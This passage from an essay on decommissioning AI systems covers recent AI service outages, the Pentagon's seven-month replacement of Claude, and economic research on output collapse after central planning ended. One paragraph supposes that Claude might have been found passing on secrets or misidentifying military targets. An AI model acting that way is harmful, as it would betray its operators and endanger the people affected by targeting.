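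The counts do give a rough idea of who depends on which services. People report far fewer problems with Microsoft's Copilot at weekends, as one would expect of a tool built into office work. The counts also suggest a weakness in using a second AI supplier as a fallback. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business drew more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and one at Microsoft's drew nearly 96,000 nine days later. Such failures can spread to AI services, so two models from different developers may stop together if both run on the same cloud.

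ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*, although outages of single services are common. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI traced its trouble to a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It fixed the routing at about 8:17, though errors returned later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that affected Claude's website, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. That problem ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

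Kapoor (2026) noted in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* that more than 43,000 users reported problems with ChatGPT and a few had trouble with Google's Gemini. The apology to "compute partners" suggests that other companies were running their services in Memphis, but it does not establish that this is why Claude or ChatGPT went down. None of the three companies has identified a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they shared a hidden dependency or just had bad luck. Either way, a firm that used ChatGPT and kept Claude in reserve was prepared to lose either one, but could have lost both for part of that morning.

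Multiplying up the harm of an outage would give a poor estimate of the harm of a permanent shutdown, because the harm per day can change over time. A programmer who cannot reach Claude at eight can often finish the work after lunch, so much of the harm from an outage is delay. After a month, the delays turn into missed contracts and untreated patients, and the harm per day may well rise. It could also fall as people adapt, for example if a haulier found another way to plan its routes within a week. A three-hour outage ends before either can happen. It is also too short for employers to rehire their former dispatchers, so nobody finds out whether they would come back or how well they would do the work.

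It is also hard to tell from outages how much damage they do even in the short term, because Downdetector counts complaints and the companies' status pages record errors, but neither measures lost work. A hundred thousand students with a minor inconvenience could file more reports than one hospital with a serious problem.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, much longer than the September outage, but hardly anyone depended on those models yet. The Pentagon is the best example of an organisation that had an AI system withdrawn after building its work around it.

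### The Pentagon replaces Claude

Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the armed forces began using it in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it still relied on Claude alone on the classified networks. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting, describes Claude as deeply integrated into the main American intelligence and data systems. It sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped analysts identify possible targets.

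The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used Claude. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Fine Day Radio, a local radio station's website. To remove Claude, Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as connect a different model. The Pentagon's programmers had also come to rely on Claude Code for everyday work.

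This arrangement ended in a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered the six-month phase-out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. A formal notice in early March declared Anthropic and its products a risk "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026), even though the Pentagon was going to keep using those products until the end of August.

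Organisations that could stop using Claude quickly did so. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Within days, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 20 March, the Marine Corps said it would not be using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The start-ups no doubt moved faster because they stood to lose their main customer, and a small firm presumably has less to rebuild than an intelligence network does.

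Forecasts for the rest of the Pentagon varied widely. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, expected little disruption because the department was already bringing in other models. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The website Circlo gave estimates of 12 to 18 months for the whole transition, with a substantial loss of productivity and the expense of recertifying systems.

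The forecasters were partly talking about different jobs. Installing another model is simple, as a source told Scientific American. Adapting everything that people have built around the old model takes longer. A prompt that got Claude to summarise drone footage reliably may produce subtly different summaries with another model, and somebody has to check them before an analyst uses them to help choose a target.

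Some staff did not want to make the change. Fine Day Radio described personnel "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building new workflows with Claude, which would have added to the work of removing it. Circlo reported that defence IT staff and contractors thought Claude better than competitors such as Grok, and that several agencies were deliberately delaying in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Delaying was reasonable for any one office, because finishing early would have wasted effort if a settlement came. But if every office delays, nobody uses the months that a staged withdrawal allows for building replacements.

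On 27 August, six months after the order, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the measures that Anthropic had challenged, including the supply-chain label, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, however, and on 25 September an appeals court in a separate case upheld its blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon could choose another supplier without a finding that Anthropic was dangerous, and the withdrawal continued throughout both cases.

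Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say what he was counting. If the Pentagon moved the easy workloads first, the remaining work could take far more than a tenth of the total effort.

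### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But according to 吳's summary, several of the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude until early October to process intelligence and help identify targets, including in operations against Iran. 吳 does not name the system, but the description closely matches what Maven does.

Both accounts could be true. The Pentagon might have moved Maven to other models while analysts continued to use Claude for similar work in another system, as part of the 10 per cent that Michael said remained. "Transitioned" could also mean that a new model was working in Maven before anyone had removed the old one, which is a sensible way to stage a withdrawal. But if the Pentagon was still testing replacements for its classified systems on 8 June, Maven as a whole probably did not stop using Claude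 much before the summer, even if the Marine Corps had stopped in March.

Neither account is easy to check, because Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition and the BBC's sources are anonymous. The disagreement matters because Maven was where removing Claude should have been hardest. If the Pentagon managed it by early summer, even a deeply embedded model can be replaced in four or five months, but if it took until October, removing Claude from Maven took as long as removing it from everything else put together.

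### How well did the staged withdrawal work?

The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The withdrawal took just over seven months instead of six, and Qué! noted that nobody had explained the delay. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration would be painful. But the Pentagon needed far less than the 12 to 18 months that some had predicted. A firm deadline, rival suppliers eager for the work and a very large budget probably all helped, and few hospitals or haulage firms would have any of these. The pessimists may also have been right about recertification, and some of that work may have continued after Claude was removed.

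The harm done by the change is much harder to assess, because no one has published a measurement. Michael said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that they found Grok faster than both. But he was responsible for the transition, so he had a reason to praise it. The comparison was also unfair, because the users were judging new models against an older one. Every developer released better models during those seven months, so the Pentagon might have seen an improvement even if the switch itself did harm.

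Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. A better platform would have closed much of that gap with any good model, so the comparison does not measure the harm of removing Claude. Outsiders could measure that harm only if the Pentagon had recorded and published how quickly and accurately analysts worked before the order, during the change and afterwards. If it has such records, they are probably classified.

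Even a good measurement would have shown only what it takes to rebuild software around a new supplier, because the Pentagon replaced one AI system with another instead of returning the work to people. The analysts did not regain any skills they had lost, and the Pentagon depended on AI at least as much in October as it had in February.

The case is also weak evidence about how quickly an owner should withdraw a dangerous system. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over a contract and had not found a fault in Claude. It kept using Claude for seven months, including during military operations, while calling Anthropic a threat to national security. It acted as though *K*, the harm of running the system during the withdrawal in the earlier inequality, was small. That was probably correct, so it could withdraw Claude slowly without much harm.

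If the Pentagon had instead discovered in March 2026 that Claude was passing on secrets or misidentifying targets, it would still have been more than a month away, by Stanley's estimate, from starting to move the work in Iran to another model. Michael later called relying on a single model a mistake, and in those weeks it would have been a serious one, because commanders would have had to choose between using a model they knew was unsafe and relying on analysts who had grown used to working with it.

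## Why did output collapse when central planning was removed?

Unlike the Pentagon, which had other AI models to replace Claude, the governments that abolished central planning after 1989 had no other planner to replace the old one. Factory managers, who had taken their orders from the plan, now had to settle among themselves what to make, whom to supply and what to charge, and output fell in nearly every country.

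Output fell, although under standard economic theory removing the plan should have raised it by reducing waste. A Soviet factory typically used about three times the inputs of a Western one. Economists have proposed several explanations for the fall, and which one is right matters for any shutdown. If output fell because much of it had been worthless, little was lost and no preparation could have saved it. But if factories lost suppliers they could not replace in time, preparing replacements in advance would have prevented some of the harm.

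### How far did output fall?

According to official figures, Poland's output fell by 12 per cent in 1990, but the country was growing again after two years and had almost regained its 1989 level by 1995. Russia's output in 1995 was 60 per cent of its 1989 level, and Ukraine's was 46 per cent. Both later fell further. Ukraine took eight years to return to growth, and Popov's *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* reports that neither country had regained its 1989 output by 2005.

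In *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000), Åslund argues that such figures greatly exaggerate the fall. He measures the fall in the former Soviet republics from 1991, the last year of communism there, and then makes several corrections.

| Output in 1995 | Official figure | Including unreported work | After all of Åslund's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland (1989 = 100) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 120 |
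| Russia (1991 = 100) | 65.3 | 85.5 | 94 |
| Ukraine (1991 = 100) | 52.2 | 76.0 | 85 |

Counting unreported work changes the output figures most in Russia and Ukraine. Under central planning, managers exaggerated their output because their bonuses depended on it, whereas the new private firms hid theirs from the tax authorities. Economists estimated the hidden output from electricity use, which they assumed rises and falls with total output. By their estimate, unreported work grew from 12 per cent of output in the former Soviet countries in 1989 to 36 per cent in 1994. In Poland its share was smaller in 1995 than in 1989, so counting it lowers Poland's 1995 output relative to 1989.

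Åslund also lowers the starting level of output, because the planned economies had counted worthless goods as output. Soviet fishermen caught excellent fish, which factories turned into tins that were often inedible, and statisticians recorded the processing as an addition to output. He uses the fall in industry's share of the economy to measure how much of this waste stopped. In Poland that share fell from 52 to 34 per cent, so he cuts Polish output in 1989 by 18 per cent, which turns a small fall by 1995 into a large rise. He also makes a smaller deduction for the subsidies that some countries had received through cheap imports from their neighbours.

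The unreported work was real, but the electricity method probably overstates it. Åslund notes that energy use per unit of output rose everywhere at first, so a country's electricity use could hold steady while its output fell. His deduction for worthless goods is more doubtful because it treats all of industry's relative decline as waste removed. A sound tractor factory that closed because its only engine supplier stopped delivering would count as an improvement. Starting in 1991 also leaves out what the Soviet Union lost earlier, while the planners' authority was crumbling, and that loss is arguably part of the harm from removing the plan.

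Even so, the fall in the former Soviet Union was deep. Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, cite an estimate, adjusted for unreported work, that output there fell by 35 per cent between 1989 and 1994. Poland's output fell far less. Åslund cites a recalculation from consumption, investment and exports that puts the fall in 1990 at only 4.9 per cent. A good explanation of the collapse has to account for this difference as well as the fall itself.

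### Goods that nobody would buy

Kornai (1994), in *Transformational Recession*, used the example of Hungary to trace the slump to several causes. Under the plan, goods were so scarce that customers took whatever a factory offered. Once governments freed prices and trade, customers could refuse, and factories had to look for buyers. The economy also had to change what it produced, and the arrangements that had coordinated firms stopped working properly. Most later explanations put more weight on one of these causes.

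A survey of about 500 Russian industrial firms shows how quickly the customers' position changed. In 1991, 82 per cent said a shortage of materials limited their production, and only 4 per cent mentioned weak demand. In 1992, the year the government freed most prices, 46 per cent mentioned materials and 51 per cent mentioned demand.

Demand for a factory's goods could be weak even if people had not stopped spending. Popov, in the earlier *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000), points out that prices in most of these countries rose by several hundred per cent after the reforms, which is hard to reconcile with a general lack of spending. He thinks the main problem was that planners had put too much into weapons and heavy industry and too little into shops and banks. In 1990, machine-building employed 46 per cent of Russia's industrial workers. The Soviet republics also traded with each other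 at prices far from world levels. At world prices, ten of the fourteen republics other than Russia would have had trade deficits of 9 to 30 per cent of their output, and they could not pay for these once actual prices moved towards world levels.

New prices exposed these mistakes. Between 1990 and 1998, Russian industries whose relative prices fell tended to lose more output. Changes in relative prices account for about 40 per cent of the differences in lost output between the eleven industries Popov compares.

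Total output would not fall if some industries grew as quickly as others shrank, but building new capacity takes money and time. Popov illustrates this with a country where uncompetitive factories make a fifth of all output. The country invests 10 per cent of its output each year, and each unit of investment adds a third of a unit to annual output, so new capacity adds about 3.3 per cent a year. If all the uncompetitive factories close at once, output drops by a fifth and, at that rate of growth, takes nearly seven years to recover.

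Popov also compared 28 countries and found that inherited distortions, pre-reform income and whether a country suffered a war together accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in how output had changed by 1996. The World Bank's review of the first ten years of the transition likewise found that starting conditions were critical to the early fall in output.

But Popov's measure of distortion includes the volume of trade between Soviet republics. A republic with a high score had an industry built around the wrong prices and many suppliers who were suddenly in a foreign country. Its output might have fallen because nobody wanted its goods, or because it could no longer get the parts to make them. The comparison does not separate these two causes, so it is weaker evidence for a supply shock from distorted industry than the close statistical fit suggests.

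### Between the old institutions and the new

Western factories also depend on particular suppliers, but they can often find another supplier, sue one that breaks a contract, or buy it outright. Many suppliers also behave well because they want next year's order. Under the plan, a factory manager had a cruder protection, an official who could compel delivery. Blanchard and Kremer imagine a manager whose friend in the ministry made sure that an engine part arrived from the only factory that made it. After the reforms, the friend could no longer do this, and the Western protections did not yet work.

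The arrangements that could replace central planning took time to build. Courts enforced contracts poorly, and a firm close to bankruptcy had little that a court could seize. Payment on delivery would have protected suppliers if a customer failed, but most state firms were short of cash. Managers also had less reason to keep a customer happy for the sake of future orders, because everyone knew that many state firms would close or change suppliers.

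Popov blames much of the collapse on this institutional gap. Countries did better where the state kept collecting a similar share of national output in revenue, and where the rule of law was strong relative to the level of democracy. With these measures, inflation and starting conditions, he can account for more than 85 per cent of the differences between the 28 countries. However, a close fit is easy to get with several variables and so few countries. Falling output also makes taxes harder to collect, so it may have caused some of the state's weakness.

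Roland and Verdier (1999) show in *Transition and the output fall* that output can drop simply because all firms are looking for new partners at the same time. In their model, firms invest only after finding a long-term partner. A gearbox factory, for instance, will not buy tools to fit a tractor maker's design until it knows which tractor maker it will supply. During the search, old production links break, investment falls, and firms do not replace worn-out machines.

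Even a justified closure can reduce output for a while, because people lose what they have learnt about the enterprise and need time to learn as much about its replacement. *Industry Evolution and Transition* treats this knowledge as a kind of capital. If reform speeds up closures and openings, productivity falls in the short run, even where the new technology is better.

### The disorganisation model

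Disorganisation is the loss of output when production chains break because old links between firms dissolve before new ones exist. Blanchard and Kremer show that this can happen even when the firms are still in business and would produce more by continuing to work together.

In their model, a state factory needs *n* inputs, each from a different supplier. It makes *n* units of output, worth 1 each, if it gets every input, and nothing if even one is missing. Each supplier also has an outside offer, perhaps from a foreign buyer or a small private workshop, which is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and *c*. Only the supplier knows what its offer is worth. The factory offers all suppliers the same price *p*, which they can accept or refuse but not negotiate. If any of them refuses, the factory stops and they all use their outside offers.

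A supplier accepts when its outside offer is worth less than *p*, which happens with probability *p*/*c*. All *n* suppliers accept with probability (*p*/*c*)ⁿ, and the factory then keeps *n*(1 − *p*). Its expected profit is therefore

(*p*/*c*)ⁿ × *n*(1 − *p*)

A higher price makes it more likely that everyone will supply, but leaves the factory less profit if they do. The best compromise is where *n*(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives

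*p* = *n*/(*n* + 1)

If *c* is below this price, the factory need only pay *c*, and everybody supplies. This was the position before the reforms, when suppliers had almost nowhere else to go. Once *c* rises above that price, the probability that they all supply becomes

[*n*/((*n* + 1)*c*)]ⁿ

If the best possible outside offer is worth 1.25, the average offer is 0.625, far less than the 1 that each input is worth in the factory. The results for different numbers of suppliers are as follows.

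| Suppliers (*n*) | Price offered | Chance that all supply | Chance that the factory is the best use of the inputs | Expected output per supplier (previously 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 80% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 17% | 98% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4% | over 99.9% | 0.65 |

With ten suppliers, the inputs would almost always be worth more in the factory than outside it, yet the factory runs only 4 per cent of the time. Total output falls by about a third, even counting what the suppliers earn elsewhere. This happens even though the factory's manager has made no mistake. The manager can't tell which suppliers have good offers and which are bluffing, so keeping the few who might leave would mean paying all of them more.

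The loss is greatest when outside offers are mediocre. If they are poor, no supplier leaves, and if they are very good, the suppliers earn enough elsewhere to make up for the factory's closure. With four suppliers, total output returns to its old level once *c* reaches about 2. The damage may be smaller than in the model, because a growing private sector also creates new suppliers, making each existing one less important. But as Blanchard and Kremer point out, new suppliers take time to appear, while existing ones can leave immediately.

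Production can also break down when all the firms know each other's offers. Blanchard and Kremer describe a chain of firms in which each must finish its work before it bargains with the next, and each pair splits the gains equally. With four steps of processing, the supplier of the raw material can expect at most one-sixteenth of the finished good's value. It will sell to anyone outside the chain who offers more, even if the finished good is worth ten times that offer. A contract that everyone signed in advance would solve this if a court would enforce it.

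Staff can behave similarly if they must decide whether to leave before knowing whether their colleagues will stay. Blanchard and Kremer consider a firm where each worker produces 1 if all the key people stay, but only 0.2 if any of them has to be replaced. Outside offers range from 0 to 1.01, so almost everyone would be better off if they all stayed. With two key workers, expected output per worker is 0.92. With three it is 0.21, because doubting that the others will stay gives each worker a reason to leave, which in turn gives the others more reason to doubt.

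These breakdowns require both better outside offers and a planner who can no longer compel people to deliver. If *c* were only slightly above 1, even a small fine for failing to supply would keep the factory running. Soviet output may have started falling before the plan ended because such threats were weakening. Blanchard and Kremer also suggest that output did not collapse in China partly because the state kept some delivery quotas.

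### Did complicated goods fall further?

If the model is right, goods that need many inputs should have suffered most. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with output figures from the early 1990s for 159 goods in nine countries, including Russia but not Poland or Ukraine. They measured the complexity of each industry as

complexity = 1 − Σ*φ*ⱼ²

where *φ*ⱼ is the share of input *j* in the industry's production. An industry with a single input scores 0, and one that uses ten inputs equally scores 0.9. Cotton products scored 0.19 and medical equipment 0.94.

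Output of the average good dropped by 46 per cent. Output of a good one standard deviation more complex than average dropped by roughly another 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on which other influences Blanchard and Kremer allowed for. The larger fall for complex goods supports the model, but other causes account for most of the collapse.

Some of the difference may reflect durability rather than broken links, since people put off buying durable goods in any recession and durable goods tend to be complex. When Blanchard and Kremer allowed for durability alone, the effect of complexity shrank by about 40 per cent and became only weakly significant, though it recovered once they also allowed for rising input costs. The complexity index is also crude. It ranks logging as more complex than railway equipment, and it counts an input that a factory can buy from dozens of firms the same as one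 that a single firm makes, although only the second kind causes trouble in the model.

Åslund's account predicts much the same pattern for a different reason. He describes Soviet raw materials as excellent, metals and chemicals as shoddy, and consumer goods as worse. If so, customers with a choice would have abandoned the most heavily processed goods first, and those often have the most inputs. Blanchard and Kremer controlled for the gap between domestic and world prices, which made little difference to their result, but that gap is a poor measure of whether customers wanted the product.

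Better evidence would come from individual transactions. In *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, Marin and Schnitzer reproduced the result with data on 165 barter deals made in Ukraine in 1997 and the firms involved. They also argue that barter preserved some trade. When a firm could not get credit, goods could serve as a kind of collateral, giving the other side some assurance that the firm would keep its word. Recanatini and Ryterman (2000), in *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, agree that disorganisation reduced output but consider the theory incomplete because it leaves out the alternative institutions that emerge after the old coordination breaks down.

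Surveys of shortages suggest that disorganisation mattered much more in some countries than in others. In Poland, the share of firms reporting that shortages of supplies or workers limited their production fell from 62 per cent in October 1989 to 37 per cent in January 1990, when the main reforms began, and to 10 per cent by April. Output still fell in 1990, so broken supply links can't have been the main reason. Weak demand and the decline of unwanted industries fit the Polish case better.

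In Russia, by contrast, industry still lost 18 per cent of its working hours to full stoppages in 1994. Firms attributed 35 per cent of this lost time to a lack of materials and 53 per cent to a lack of demand. In Kyrgyzstan in 1993, between 26 and 63 per cent of firms, depending on the industry, named shortages of materials as their main problem. Industries there that bought more of their materials abroad did not report more shortages, so the collapse of trade between republics was probably not the only cause. These answers are imperfect evidence, because prices in Kyrgyzstan were rising by 23 per cent a month, and any deep recession can bankrupt suppliers and leave their customers short of materials. Still, they fit the view that disorganisation, as well as distorted industry and weak demand, reduced output in the former Soviet Union.

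Blanchard and Kremer speculate that Central Europe suffered less because factories in many Soviet republics were more specialised, so more of them depended on a single partner, and were further from Western firms that might have replaced it. Retail trade did not collapse, because people could open new shops quickly. The harm from removing a coordinator therefore depends on how many links rely on it, and on whether people can form new ones before the old ones break. Even if a tractor factory can replace thirty-nine of its forty suppliers within a month, it cannot make tractors if the remaining supplier was the only one that made the engine.

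## Did gradual reform do less harm than shock therapy?

The argument for gradual reform, and for decommissioning an AI system in stages, is roughly that the tractor factory might have found someone else to make its engines if it had kept its old suppliers for another three years. Supporters of shock therapy replied that people who had done well under the plan would use those years to protect their own position, leaving the factory no better prepared. Economists have argued about this since 1990. The evidence does not settle which side was right overall, but the case against rushing privatisation is stronger than the case against freeing prices quickly.

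### The case for speed

In January 1990 Poland freed most of its prices at once and made its currency convertible. The same year, the economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs argued that speed was the most important element of reform, according to *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, a survey of the debate by Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014).

One reason for speed was that the reforms depend on each other. Roháč explains in *What Are the Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions?* that if a government frees prices without controlling the money supply, inflation will soar. If it frees prices but still covers every factory's losses, managers have little reason to respond to the new prices. If a government reforms one thing at a time, each reform may therefore fail because the others are missing.

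Reformers also had political reasons to hurry. They expected the public to tolerate painful changes only briefly, and they feared that delay would create powerful opponents. For example, a factory manager who could buy oil at the plan's low price and sell it at the market price would profit as long as the reform stayed half finished. He could then spend some of the profit on lobbying to keep it that way.

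Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016), in a paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that this happened in much of the former Soviet Union, where communist officials wanted time to become the new owners. They count 0.49 billionaires per million people in the former Soviet republics that reformed gradually and 0.11 in the Baltic states, which reformed quickly. These figures support their argument only weakly, because Russia's oil and metals would probably have produced some billionaires under any policy.

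### The case for steps

Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist in the late 1990s, agreed that governments had to control inflation early. But he wanted them to free markets gradually and develop institutions, and he blamed shock therapy for "the undermining of the basic social fabric of society", as Roháč quotes him. Gérard Roland, another economist, concluded in 2001 that freeing prices and privatising "may not deliver successful outcomes" without adequate institutions.

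Popov also gives more weight to institutions than to speed, but he explains why speed could do harm even where institutions work well. In his example of a country where uncompetitive factories make a fifth of all output, he also works out what happens if they close gradually instead of all at once. Let *Y* be total output, starting at 100, and *C* the output of the competitive industries, starting at 80. The uncompetitive industries shrink by a share *a* every year, and all new investment goes to the competitive ones, which grow by a thirtieth of total output. In year *n*,

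*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ + *Y*ₙ/30

*Y*ₙ = *C*ₙ + 20(1 − *a*)ⁿ

These equations give the following results.

| Yearly decline of uncompetitive industries | Lowest output | Time to regain starting level | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (immediate closure) | 83 | 7 years | 112 |
| 30% | 96 | about 5 years | 115 |
| 10% | never below 100 | no fall | 124 |

Popov assumes that the old factories' machines wear out at ten per cent a year if nobody replaces them. Closing factories more slowly than that would mean putting new money into industries with no future. His general rule is that reform should go no faster than investment can build replacements.

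Slow closure looks so good here partly because the example counts everything the old factories make at full value. If some of it is worthless, like Åslund's inedible tinned fish, keeping those factories open gains less than the table shows. The example also assumes that the old industries never take new investment away from the new ones. Supporters of shock therapy doubted this, because a factory that stays open for ten years can lobby for subsidies throughout that time.

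### What do comparisons between countries show?

Iwasaki and Suzuki classified 137 studies of the debate and found that 95 favoured gradualism, 29 favoured speed and 13 were neutral. But only 46 used statistics to support their case. The few studies that tested their claims properly mostly favoured speed. They add that the debate has lasted so long partly because fast and slow reformers did not end up with clearly different economic results.

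Havrylyshyn and colleagues disagree, and think 25 years of data have settled the question in favour of rapid reform. They use an index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) that runs from 1 for a centrally planned economy to 4.3 for an industrialised market economy. They count a country as a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three or four years. On average, these countries had shorter recessions, higher incomes later on and less poverty. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day rose above 40 per cent in the slower former Soviet republics but stayed very low in Central Europe and the Baltic states.

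Havrylyshyn and colleagues also respond to the argument that countries should have improved their institutions before freeing their markets. They report that no post-communist country did so, and that the countries that freed markets fastest also improved their institutions fastest. This is a fair reply to leaders who used missing institutions as an excuse for delay, but it does not show that building institutions first would have failed, since no country tried it.

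One weakness of the comparison is that all the rapid reformers were in Central Europe or the Baltic region, close to rich customers and investors. Havrylyshyn and colleagues point out that the Baltic states reformed before the European Union offered them a path to membership, but those states had the same neighbours with or without that offer.

The other weakness is that the groups depend partly on how the reforms turned out. Russia's score rose almost as much as Poland's between 1991 and 1994, but Havrylyshyn and colleagues call Russia an "aborted big-bang" because its government later reversed some of the reforms. Croatia and Slovenia missed the threshold but count as rapid because they had caught up by 1995. If a deep slump makes politicians abandon reform, a fast reformer whose economy collapses will drop out of the fast group, and the average for the rest will look better.

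Popov estimates how several influences together affected output in 28 countries, rather than sorting the countries into groups. During the collapse, from 1989 to 1996, countries that had liberalised more by 1995 did no better or worse than others, once he allowed for starting conditions, inflation and the strength of institutions. In the recovery, liberalisation seems to have helped. For each additional point a country's liberalisation score rose between 1995 and 2003, its output in 2005 was higher by 26 to 29 per cent of its 1995 level.

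This would make sense if freeing markets closes bad factories first and creates good ones later. But the countries that liberalised most after 1995 were largely those that had liberalised least before then, and many of their economies had shrunk the most. Some of their fast growth may therefore have been a rebound. Popov tries to allow for this by including the size of the earlier fall in some of his estimates.

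He also worries that the effect could run the other way, with a slump causing a government to slow its reforms. He therefore predicts each country's liberalisation score from its level of democracy and uses the prediction instead of the actual score. Liberalisation then appears harmful during the collapse, and for the years up to 1998 each extra point on the score is associated with output more than a fifth lower.

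That result is doubtful, because the method works only if democracy affected output solely through liberalisation. Popov himself argues that early democratisation also weakened the state, which reduced output directly. When he includes both democracy and the actual liberalisation score, the estimated effect of liberalisation is slightly positive and could be due to chance. His figures therefore support the claim that speed mattered less than starting conditions much better than they support the claim that speed did harm.

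Babecký and Havránek (2013), in *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, combined 537 estimates from 60 studies of 26 countries. The studies used different scales, so Babecký and Havránek converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

*r* = *t*/√(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations minus the number of things estimated. The average was −0.05 for growth within about a year of a reform and 0.15 for long-run growth. Correcting for weak methods and for researchers' tendency to publish some kinds of result more than others changed these averages to −0.38 and 0.27.

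By their rough conversion, a typical reform lowers growth by 0.4 percentage points at first and then raises it by 0.3 points a year. At those rates, output returns to its old path in the third year, and in the fourth year the country finishes making up the output it lost. Freeing foreign trade brought short-run losses about 20 per cent smaller and long-run gains about 40 per cent larger than other reforms did.

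A typical reform in this calculation is only about a third of a point on the EBRD index. Even a rise of a full point would lower growth by little more than one percentage point, if the effects simply add up. But output in the former Soviet Union fell by roughly a third. Either the indices leave out most of what made the reforms painful, or most of the collapse had other causes, such as broken links between firms. The estimates also concern how much a country reformed, and most can't show whether spreading the same reforms over ten years would have worked better.

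Marginal Revolution's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* (2026) presents a more recent study that found the same pattern across many countries, including some that were never communist. The researchers found some costs soon after a reform, little immediate growth, and substantial gains after several years. A Cato Institute brief on the study describes the early effects as modest. The findings support reform in general, but they don't help much in choosing between fast and slow reform.

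### China and Vietnam

China and Vietnam are a useful test because they started from similar positions and reformed at different speeds. China freed prices slowly through a dual-track system, in which a factory had to deliver a fixed quota at the plan's price but could sell anything beyond it at market prices. Existing customers kept getting their supplies while new trade grew, so China avoided much of the disorganisation that broke Soviet production chains.

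Vietnam freed most of its prices at once in 1989 and made its currency convertible, slightly before Poland did the same. Industry other than oil shrank by 6 per cent that year and did not grow in 1990, but farming did well enough to keep the whole economy growing by 5 to 6 per cent a year. Neither Vietnam nor China had the recession that every other country in Popov's comparison went through.

Freeing prices quickly therefore does not by itself make an economy collapse. Popov credits strong states, because in both countries the Communist Party stayed in power and kept the old institutions until new ones existed. Vietnam was gradualist too in the sense that it changed prices overnight but kept the officials who could make people honour their obligations.

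China and Vietnam also had less distorted economies than the Soviet Union, with less heavy industry to close. The two cases can't show whether a strong state or a better starting position protected them, and they are weak evidence of what rapid reform does to a heavily industrial country. Popov's estimates usually fit better when he leaves them out, which suggests something else, perhaps a policy of promoting exports, also helped them grow.

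Within the former Soviet Union, the slow reformers sometimes did better. In 1995 Uzbekistan scored only 1.1 on a liberalisation index, while the Baltic states scored between 2.4 and 2.9. Yet Uzbekistan's output fell by 18 per cent in the early 1990s, compared with 36 to 60 per cent in the Baltic states. By 2005 the three slowest reformers, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan and Belarus, had all passed their 1989 output.

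Havrylyshyn and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle for them. Turkmenistan had gas to sell, and Russian subsidies to Belarus were worth 10 to 20 per cent of Belarus's output. The researchers admit that even the subsidies do not fully explain Belarus. But these three countries had barely begun to dismantle central planning, so they are better evidence for keeping an old system than for removing it gradually.

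### Did rapid privatisation kill people?

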